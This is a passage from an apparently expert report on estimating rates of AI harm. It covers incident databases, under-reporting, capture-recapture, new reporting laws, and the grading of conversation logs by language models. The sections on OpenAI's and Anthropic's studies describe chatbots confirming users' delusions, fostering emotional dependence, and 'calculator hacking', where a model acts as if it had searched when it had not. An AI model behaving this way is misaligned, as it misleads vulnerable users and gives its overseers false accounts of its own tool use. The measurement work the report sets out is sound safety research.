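A value of 0 means no better than chance. The paper contains two inconsistencies. It gives the overlap as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74. It also reports a minimum of 0 collisions in one sentence and at least one collision every month in another. Correcting these errors would probably not make such a weak correlation strong.

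Part of the disagreement was unavoidable. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, a phase the DMV series never entered, so the two could have agreed in fewer than half of the months at best. Sparse counts also correlate poorly. If every collision had the same 8% chance of becoming a database entry, with about nine collisions in a typical month and a standard deviation of five, the correlation would be only about 0.4, because chance would determine which few collisions made the news. The actual correlation is lower than chance would usually make it if that 8% were constant, so the database probably didn't capture a steady share of the collisions.

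The number of incidents in a database may depend partly on press coverage. In October 2023 a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road, and Cruise suspended its service. Its collisions in the DMV reports fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In the six months after the suspension, self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to the extra press coverage. The rise was small enough to be chance, but the database clearly did not show the fall in Cruise's collisions.

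The share of the DMV's 793 collisions that reached the AI Incident Database, which is the detection probability, must be lower than 9%. Dividing the database's 75 self-driving incidents by 793 gives 9%, but some of those incidents could not appear in the DMV's files. The DMV counts collisions, however minor, involving cars under test in California. The database accepts any alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, anywhere in the world. Its self-driving entries include complaints that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a case in which a navigation app directed drivers towards wildfires.

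The same mismatch undermines a rate the researchers calculate. They divide 39 database incidents by 23.4 million miles driven in California to get 1.67 per million miles, which they call comparable to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. They warn that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses. Because the 39 incidents leave out most collisions and include events that aren't collisions, the similarity to the human figure is a coincidence.

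Abraham and colleagues conclude that formulas can't recover the true pattern from news reports, but that experts who read the reports can. They read the entries and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the main changes in California. They already knew this history, so it wasn't a blind test. Still, it suggests that incident databases are better used to learn what kinds of harm occur and when a new product starts causing them.

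### Registers, audits and surveys

The most direct way to measure ε is to find a complete register of the same events and check what fraction of them the database contains. If 10 of 200 crashes in the register are also in the database, ε is about 5%. Each crash has to be matched individually, because two lists can have similar totals but contain different events. Abraham and colleagues compared only monthly totals, so their work doesn't give a value for ε.

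Good registers are possible where many people have a reason to report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. One reporting system supplies most of these cases, but at least ten others contribute. Chatbots have no equivalent. Countries register deaths, but death certificates don't record what software the person was using.

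Without a register, researchers can examine a random sample of cases closely enough to find nearly every harm, then check which harms had already been reported. The inspector general of the US health department did this for hospitals in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Doctors reviewed the records of randomly chosen Medicare patients for harm caused by their hospital care. Hospital staff had reported only 14% of the harms, mostly because they didn't see the others as reportable.

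An audit can be small if the harm is common. If reviewers find 50 harms and 10 of them are in the database, ε is 20%, with a relative error of about 28%. But if a harm occurs once in 10 million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 500 million randomly chosen conversations to find 50 cases. For rare harms, it is more practical to start with possible victims, for example by asking coroners to check the phones of a random sample of people who died by suicide. This would measure what share of deaths with worrying chatbot conversations had reached a database, though not whether the chatbot caused them.

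Researchers can survey people about whether they were harmed and whether they reported it. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found that fewer than 5% of American fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. If that share applied to investment fraud, the 73,000 complaints in 2025 would represent about 1.5 million victims. This estimate is probably too high, since people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than people who lose $50.

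A survey also needs many respondents, because only the victims among them provide information about ε. If 20 of 2,000 people have been victims and one of those 20 reported it, the estimate of ε is 5%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.1% to 25%. Surveys can't reach people who died, and they miss victims who never realised that AI was involved.

### Comparing two incomplete lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from two incomplete lists.

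Suppose list A contains 60 harms, list B contains 40, and 12 are in both.

| | In list B | Not in list B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In list A | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Not in list A | 28 | unknown | |
| Total | 40 | | |

If the lists are independent, the harms in B are a fair test of how much A detects. List A has 12 of those 40, so its detection probability is about 30%, and the total number of harms is 60 / 0.3 = 200. In general,

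N = (number in A × number in B) / number in both.

Together the lists contain 88 different harms, so the method implies that both missed another 112. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on the only 12 harms that appear on both lists. A version adjusted for small samples gives a total of 191 harms, with an approximate 95% interval of 117 to 265.

The method fails when the same obstacle keeps a harm off both lists. Suppose there were 1,000 harms, journalists covered 200 of them, and both lists draw only on the news. If A and B independently pick up 30% and 20% of the covered harms, they will again contain 60 and 40 harms, with 12 in common. The calculation again gives 200, but this is now the number of harms in the news. The other 800 could not enter either list, and A's true detection probability is 6%.

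The error grows if both lists are more likely to include prominent stories. Suppose 40 of the 200 covered harms made headlines, and A includes 90% of these and B 60%. Of the other 160, A includes 15% and B 10%. The lists still contain 60 and 40 harms, but they now have 24 in common.

| How harms reach the lists | True total | In A | In B | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 200 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
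| Through the news, which covers 200 harms | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 12 | 200 |
| Through the news, with headline stories favoured | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 24 | 100 |

An analyst who sees only the lists can't tell the first two rows apart. In the third row, the lists overlap heavily because their compilers copied the same headlines, and this makes the lists look more complete than they are.

The two best-known AI databases probably have this problem. Mengesha and colleagues say the databases' sources overlap substantially. The OECD's monitor takes clusters of articles from a news service and uses language models to classify them. The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in stories, and 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them submit an article when they happen to read one.

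Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. The OECD's monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a separate entry. If an analyst misses that two entries describe the same harm, the measured overlap is too small and the estimated total is too large.

Data on self-harm are sparse. Of the 12 entries for 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database, only six described individual people. Of the other six, three were safety tests of chatbots and three were general stories. The OECD's monitor yielded 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. They don't report how many of these three were also among the six from the AI Incident Database. If all three were, the estimated total would be 6, and if only one was, it would be 18.

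A second list would be more useful if its reports came by a different route, such as calls to poison control centres or complaints to the company. Wei and Heim recommend separate reporting channels for different groups, because information about AI harms is spread among users, companies and others. Such channels would also make capture–recapture more reliable. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them, but they still can't detect harms that have no way of reaching any list.

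### Under-reporting of drug side effects

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have often measured how many side effects go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In each study, researchers looked intensively for side effects, for example by monitoring patients, and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

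In the equation, ε therefore has a median of about 6% and a range of 2% to 18%. The median implies 17 side effects for every report, and the range implies 6 to 50. The median would be a poor correction for a single drug's count, and a worse one for a chatbot's.

Doctors reported serious side effects more often than others in some settings, but still left most of them unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious ones. In studies of one specific serious side effect of one specific drug, the median was 85%.

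Reporting rates can vary widely between drugs, even for the same reaction. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008), in *Estimating the Extent of Reporting to FDA*, studied rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that statins occasionally cause. They multiplied the rate of hospital cases from a population study by the national use of each statin to get the expected number of cases, then compared it with the number of reports the US drug regulator had received. In effect, they solved the equation for ε with λ and E already known. About 5% of the expected cases had been reported for atorvastatin and 31% for cerivastatin. If two equally dangerous drugs had these reporting rates, one would appear about six times as dangerous as the other based on reports alone.

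Much of the difference came from publicity. About 15% of cerivastatin cases were reported before a letter warned doctors about the drug, and 35% afterwards. Reports per patient would therefore have more than doubled even if the rate of harm had stayed the same. A lawsuit against a chatbot company could have the same effect, by prompting families to look through old conversations and journalists to look for similar cases.

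Doctors' beliefs also affect what they report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijón et al., 2023) reviews 65 studies of the reasons for underreporting. More than four in five identified the belief that only serious reactions need reporting, and about a third identified doubt about whether the drug was responsible. This doubt is probably greater with AI, because a doctor can usually find out which drugs a patient takes but has little reason to ask about chatbots.

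### Is any AI harm too serious to miss?

An analyst could avoid most of the underreporting problem by counting only harms too severe to go unrecorded, much as the Pierre Auger Observatory counts only showers above the energy at which it detects nearly all of them.

Fatal crashes of driverless cars are probably the best candidate for complete reporting. The police investigate them, the company knows its car was involved, the car records the crash, and the law requires a report. Reporting of serious injuries may be nearly as complete. Minor collisions are less certain to be reported, and many involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers need to correct for this underreporting.

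Even here, a news-based database would be the wrong source. Abraham and colleagues used the AI Incident Database's severity field to grade the 75 self-driving incidents. None fell into the most severe category, although several people had died, including a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. The researchers think the field measures effects on regulation or society more than physical injury. Anyone who used it to select the most serious cases would have left out the deaths.

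Authorities in rich countries record nearly every death, but they seldom record whether a chatbot played a part in it. The person who died may have deleted the conversations, or the family may be unable to unlock the phone. Even a harm as severe as a suicide after months of chatbot use may therefore never be counted as an AI incident.

Some fraud also goes unreported. A company that loses $25 million to a deepfake may make the news, but other companies may prefer to keep such losses quiet. Even among public cases, the AI's developer is often unknown. Booth notes that this is true of more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023. These cases still belong in a count of all AI harm, but they can't be included in the rate for a particular product.

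Slow harms may be the hardest to detect, even when they are serious. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to prove it, and the lender may replace the model before anyone else notices.

A near-complete record will therefore probably require a law that covers a few clearly defined harms. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend making reports compulsory at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, and accepting voluntary reports of lesser ones. They worry that a broad or vague duty would swamp regulators with inconsistent reports. Their proposal would also help measurement, because ε could be close to 1 for the compulsory category. The voluntary reports would still help identify new kinds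 of harm, but they couldn't be used to calculate rates.

### What the new laws require

Article 73 of the AI Act comes closest to this for AI in general. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. A provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or that a link is reasonably likely, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law.

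The duty to report incidents has not yet begun for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the chapter on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It doesn't explicitly change the start date of Article 73, but according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty starts on the same two dates.

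The coverage will have large gaps. A general chatbot is not high-risk unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because other laws already cover injuries, so a count of reports under Article 73 would leave out patients injured by AI devices. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This requirement has applied since August 2025 and could cover harm from a popular chatbot.

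Two American states have narrower laws, which apply only to a handful of leading AI developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues say both cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Sixty separate suicides would therefore probably not qualify, even if the same chatbot contributed to all of them.

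| Law | What developers must report | In force | Public count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Not required |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control | January 2026 | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
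| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | January 2027 | Not required, according to Mengesha and colleagues |

None of these laws is likely to produce a public count of ordinary serious harm. In the EU, national authorities must pass reports on to the Commission, but Mengesha and colleagues find no duty to combine the two streams of reports or to publish them. They also describe SB 53 as having no public disclosure requirement. This is true of individual reports, but the law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A summary that listed no incidents would give little information about harms below the threshold.

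The EU's reporting system has aims other than measurement, and *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists them as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. Wei and Heim warn that learning from incidents and holding companies accountable often require different systems, because a company that fears a fine has a reason not to report. Article 73 also gives a provider some room to decide that a link between an incident and its system is unlikely. A legal duty to report raises ε, but measuring the increase still requires an audit of the reports.

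Article 73 doesn't require providers to say how many people used the system, either. The Commission could partly fix this through the template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after release, which it has until 2 September 2027 to issue, along with guidance. If providers had to state exposure in a standard unit on that template, regulators could at least divide the number of reports they receive by exposure.

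### Setting honest bounds

Until someone measures ε, the recorded count can still serve as a lower bound on the true number of harms, which is how Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases. This works only if the recorded harms are real, separate and of the right kind, so an analyst has to remove duplicates, general stories and safety tests. In the self-harm case, Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD matches, but their minimum from the AI Incident Database still included general stories and safety tests, so it isn't a reliable lower bound. Even in a cleaned list, many entries are allegations, so a lower bound on the harm that AI caused also needs evidence of causation.

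A lower bound on the rate must also allow for chance. Suppose a database contains 10 confirmed harms from 100 million conversations. The exact 95% interval for the expected number of recorded harms is 4.80 to 18.39. If every harm was recorded (ε = 1), the rate is between 0.48 and 1.84 per 10 million conversations. If some harms went unrecorded (ε < 1), both figures would be higher, so 0.48 is a defensible lower bound but 1.84 is not an upper bound.

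The analyst can then divide the whole interval by several values of ε. The last three rows below use the range from Hazell and Shakir's review, only to illustrate how incomplete a voluntary reporting system can be.

| Share of harms recorded | Estimated rate per 10 million conversations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.48 to 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.96 to 3.7 |
| 18% | 5.6 | 2.7 to 10 |
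| 6% | 17 | 8 to 31 |
| 2% | 50 | 24 to 92 |

If the analyst can defend only a range of 2% to 18% for ε, the rate could be anywhere from 2.7 to 92 per 10 million, a factor of 34. Chance contributes a factor of about 4 and the uncertainty in ε a factor of 9. More exposure would reduce only the part due to chance, so an audit that narrowed ε to between 5% and 10% would narrow the range more than any number of extra conversations.

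Trends are easier to defend than levels because ε, the share of harms recorded, cancels out if it stays the same. But it often changes. If ε may have risen or fallen by a factor of up to c between two years, and the count per unit of exposure grew by a factor of R, then the true rate could have changed by any factor from R/c to R × c. For cerivastatin, c was about 2.3. The AI Incident Database grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025, so a change in reporting as large as cerivastatin's could account for the whole increase, even before allowing for the growth in use.

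## Measuring rates by sampling conversation logs

A chatbot company can look for harms without waiting for reports, because it stores the conversations in which many harms begin. It can draw a random sample, have a language model grade each conversation against a written definition, and multiply the flagged share by the total number of conversations. If the model flags 150 of 1 million sampled conversations for dangerous advice about medicines, the rate is about 15 per 100,000. At that rate, a service with 3 billion conversations a month would have about 450,000 such conversations.

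The company knows the exposure exactly because it chose the sample size. A conversation is equally likely to be sampled whether or not the user complained or a journalist heard about it. The precision depends on the number of flagged conversations, so 150 flags give a 95% interval of roughly ±16%, however large the service is.

A search of conversation logs can miss harms that nobody decided to look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Although the company had the conversations, its probability of detecting these problems was close to zero.

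### Who is missing from the sample

Even a developer usually can't sample all the conversations people have with its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, uses conversations only from people who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, the business product ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and all API traffic. For technical reasons, it also excludes conversations with attached files. A companion app built on OpenAI's API would therefore be missing from the sample, even if many people used it.

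Suppose 60% of conversations are eligible for sampling, and these contain 10 harmful replies per 100,000 conversations. If the other 40% contain none, the overall rate is 6 per 100,000. If their rate is three times the sampled rate, the overall rate is 18. The excluded conversations could have a lower rate, because business use is probably safer than average, or a higher one, because people may choose a Temporary Chat for the subjects that trouble them most. A larger sample of eligible conversations wouldn't show which is true. Developers could at least publish each excluded group's share of total use, so that outsiders could calculate such bounds.

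### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

The best-known estimates from logs come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below applies the company's percentages to 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT had already passed that total, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
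|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The two percentages for suicide are defined differently. The share of users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The psychosis figures are easier to compare. With the mid-2025 average of about 25 messages per user per week, they imply that flagged users sent three or four flagged messages a week on average.

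A weekly share also can't be read as a yearly one. Over a year, the share of users showing signs of suicidal intent would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. OpenAI could work out the actual yearly share by following accounts over time.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that the estimates may change materially as definitions, methods and users change. It also warned that some people appear in more than one category, so the rows can't be added together. The company published no sample size, confidence interval or grader error rates with the percentages.

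The percentages also describe the users rather than the chatbot. Someone can express suicidal intent to a chatbot that responds perfectly, so the figures are more useful as a measure of exposure, as in the self-harm trend of Mengesha and colleagues, than as a count of harm. OpenAI estimated that an update had reduced undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it gave no starting level, so the reduction can't be turned into a rate. Clinicians who judged the same replies agreed on which were undesirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

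### Correcting for grader error

A grader makes two kinds of mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations or users that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate therefore combines real cases and false alarms:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

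This is the report's basic equation in another form. Sensitivity is the detection probability, and the false alarms are the background to subtract.

When cases are rare, the background can be larger than the signal. Suppose 0.07% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. Among 1 million users:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show the signs | 700 | 630 |
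| Don't show them | 999,300 | 999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,629 |

About 61% of the flags are false, and the observed rate is 0.163%, more than twice the true rate. The correction recovers the true rate, since (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899 ≈ 0.0007. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

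The correction is only as accurate as the specificity estimate it uses. If a grader flags 0.07% of users and has 90% sensitivity, the true rate depends on specificity as follows.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.078% |
| 99.99% | 0.067% |
| 99.95% | 0.022% |
| 99.93% | 0% |

A specificity of 99.9% would give a negative rate, which is impossible. So if OpenAI's 0.07% is the raw share of flagged users, its grader's specificity must be at least about 99.93%. With a specificity in that range, nearly all of the flags could still be right or nearly all could be wrong.

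Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of reading. By the rule of three, showing that false alarms affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations would require checking 30,000 of them and finding no false alarms. Having experts read a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. If they confirm 155 out of 400, about 39% of flags are correct, give or take 5 percentage points. The true rate is then the observed rate multiplied by 0.39 and divided by the sensitivity, or about 0.07% in the example.

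Human reviewers already read some flagged conversations for reasons other than measuring rates. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can miss intent. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages. The backlog is a serious problem for anyone hoping to intervene, but reviewers can estimate a rate from only a few hundred randomly chosen flags.

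Sensitivity is harder to check. In the example, the grader misses 70 cases among more than 998,000 unflagged users, so a reviewer would have to check about 14,000 of these users to find one missed case. Reviewers can improve their chances by starting with borderline conversations, but they will still overlook cases that they don't anticipate and the grader isn't designed to detect.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

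*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about its sample and graders than OpenAI published about its own. The researchers looked for disempowerment in 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, all from one week in December 2025. Disempowerment here means that a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values.

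Logs seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly graded the potential for disempowerment. A small model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. In one kind of severe case, users believed they were the target of coordinated surveillance, and the chatbot told them their suspicions were "CONFIRMED".

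| What the grader found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 5,000 |

Severe potential to distort users' beliefs occurred in about 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Few of these would involve serious harm in the sense used here, though some users ended relationships or lost money after acting on false beliefs.

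The rates vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. If software conversations contained almost none of the severe cases and programmers moved to a separate product, the rate of severe cases would rise from 0.076% to almost 0.13%, even if the remaining conversations stayed the same.

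The 95% interval for users who adopted distorted beliefs is 0.045% to 0.052%, but it accounts only for sampling error, not grading errors. The researchers checked their main graders against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales. Even if the model had raised no false alarms on a given scale, 50 conversations would only show that its false-alarm rate was below about 6%, which is about 80 times the rate of severe belief distortion. As with OpenAI's figure, the low observed rate gives a tighter limit, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. The researchers' summaries of severe conversations also describe many convincing cases, so a true rate near zero isn't credible.

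Sharma and colleagues call their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, because people may never return to tell the chatbot that they regret following its advice. Such missed cases do make the figures too low, but false alarms make them too high, so the bound holds only if false alarms are few. The researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples of these rarer signs on which to test the grader. They don't present their results as precise estimates, and for privacy reasons no person read the raw conversations in the main sample. Checking a small random sample of the flagged conversations, with users' permission, would have made the rates much easier to trust.

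The study also shows why developers should record graded totals every month. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Among these, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people had started giving ratings.

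### Minor events graded as serious

A grader can recognise a harmful conversation but misjudge its severity. Such errors matter most when minor events greatly outnumber serious ones, as low-energy particles outnumber high-energy ones at the Pierre Auger Observatory.

Suppose 1 million conversations include 1,000 with minor harm and 10 with serious harm. The grader correctly labels 9 of the serious ones, but also labels 2% of the minor ones as serious. The resulting count of serious harms is 29, nearly three times the true number, because 20 of them are actually minor.

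The earlier correction works here too, if the analyst applies it only to the 1,010 harmful conversations. Writing T for their number, a for the share of serious harms that the grader labels correctly and u for the share of minor harms that it upgrades,

true number of serious harms = (number labelled serious − u × T) / (a − u).

This gives (29 − 20.2) / 0.88 = 10. But if the analyst believes u is 1% instead of 2%, the answer is 21. A company should therefore test its grader on many minor harms, not only on the dramatic cases it most wants to catch.

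Anthropic's figures could easily contain this kind of error. On the test conversations, the model's severity grade matched the human grade 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time. Most mistakes were therefore between neighbouring levels, but Sharma and colleagues don't report how many rated the conversation too severely. They analysed about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, of which roughly 1,140 were severe.

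| Severe cases graded correctly | Moderate cases upgraded to severe | Corrected severe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.035% |
| 90% | 5% | 0.061% |
| 70% | 2% | 0.098% |

These error rates are hypothetical, but a grader that disagrees with a person a quarter of the time could plausibly have any of them. The range is also far wider than the sampling error, which is about 6% for 1,140 conversations. The first screening step requires a smaller correction because it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have graded as moderate or severe. This correction would raise 0.076% to at most about 0.086%, since the screening step discarded fewer severe cases than mild ones.

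### Simulating a deployment before release

Sampling logs measures harm only after people have encountered it. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast a new model's rates of misbehaviour before its release. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from unsafe help with self-harm to lying about the use of tools. After the release, they graded the new model's real conversations in the same way. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

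The forecasts were mostly within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rates. For categories of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts. Knowing that a problem will get worse is useful when deciding whether to release a model, even if the predicted rate is wrong.

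The researchers' main test used GPT-5.4. They improved their method after the model's release but finalized the forecasts before looking at the results. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
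| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The figures in the last column are more recent than those of October 2025 and measure the chatbot's behaviour instead of the user's distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave no new percentages.

In all four rows, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the forecast. The forecasts did better than that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and the researchers found no evidence that they were more accurate overall. The forecasts did better when rates changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance which rates will.

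The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for information. The real rate was 21 times the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000. If the forecast came from about 200,000 conversations, it would be based on only three or four events, but the exact 95% interval would still end at about 5 per 100,000, far below the real rate, so chance can't explain the miss. The researchers attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect that most of the mismatch arose because they generated the simulated replies with a different system from the one that serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

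Simulation also shares a weakness with other methods that grade single replies. OpenAI notes elsewhere that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. The graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so they could miss harm that comes from many replies that are not alarming individually.

The researchers also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that they hadn't anticipated. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least 10 times in about 700,000 real conversations. If its expected count is 20, the Poisson distribution gives a 0.5% chance of seeing fewer than 10. Allowing for up to ten new kinds brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The detection threshold is therefore

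20 ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.003%,

or 0.00286% before rounding. That is about 28,600 replies per billion. If the threshold applied to all of the 2.5 billion messages a day that people sent ChatGPT in mid-2025, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur about 71,000 times a day and still fall below it. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4, which is good evidence against a common new problem. But unsafe help with self-harm, at 3.7 per 100,000 replies, was itself only just above the threshold.

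### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a developer's definitions more easily than its counts. Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions, so another company could apply them to its own logs. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, which makes it harder to change a prediction quietly after seeing the result. Neither step lets an outsider confirm that the sample was random or that the grader classified the flagged conversations correctly.

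Public conversations can partly substitute for private logs. WildChat is a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, from users who received free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had newer models continue 100,000 of these conversations for each release. The resulting rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private logs. The WildChat rates also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat is therefore useful for rough comparisons between companies. But only OpenAI had the real rates needed to calculate the factor of 2.4, and the error for another company's chatbot is unknown.

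Outsiders would also like to test safeguards. According to Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens*, OpenAI hasn't made public how often its safety systems fail to send the alerts they should. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reports on such failures. A failed alert proves that detection is imperfect, but estimating the failure rate requires knowing how many cases should have triggered one. An independent auditor with access to the logs could draw a fresh random sample, have clinicians grade it, and publish the sensitivity and specificity without publishing any conversation.

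### From a flagged conversation to an injury

Conversation logs don't record what happens to users after they stop typing. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A grader reading her conversations could have seen the warning but could not have known whether she later died, since most people who express suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide.

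To convert a flag rate into an injury rate, researchers need to know what share of flagged users come to harm, and what share of other users do. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 15,000 have a flagged conversation. In the following month, 1 in 500 flagged users and 1 in 20,000 others are admitted to hospital after harming themselves. That makes 30 admissions among the flagged users and about 500 among the rest. A study that followed only the flagged users would miss 94% of the injuries, even though each flagged user was 40 times as likely to be injured.

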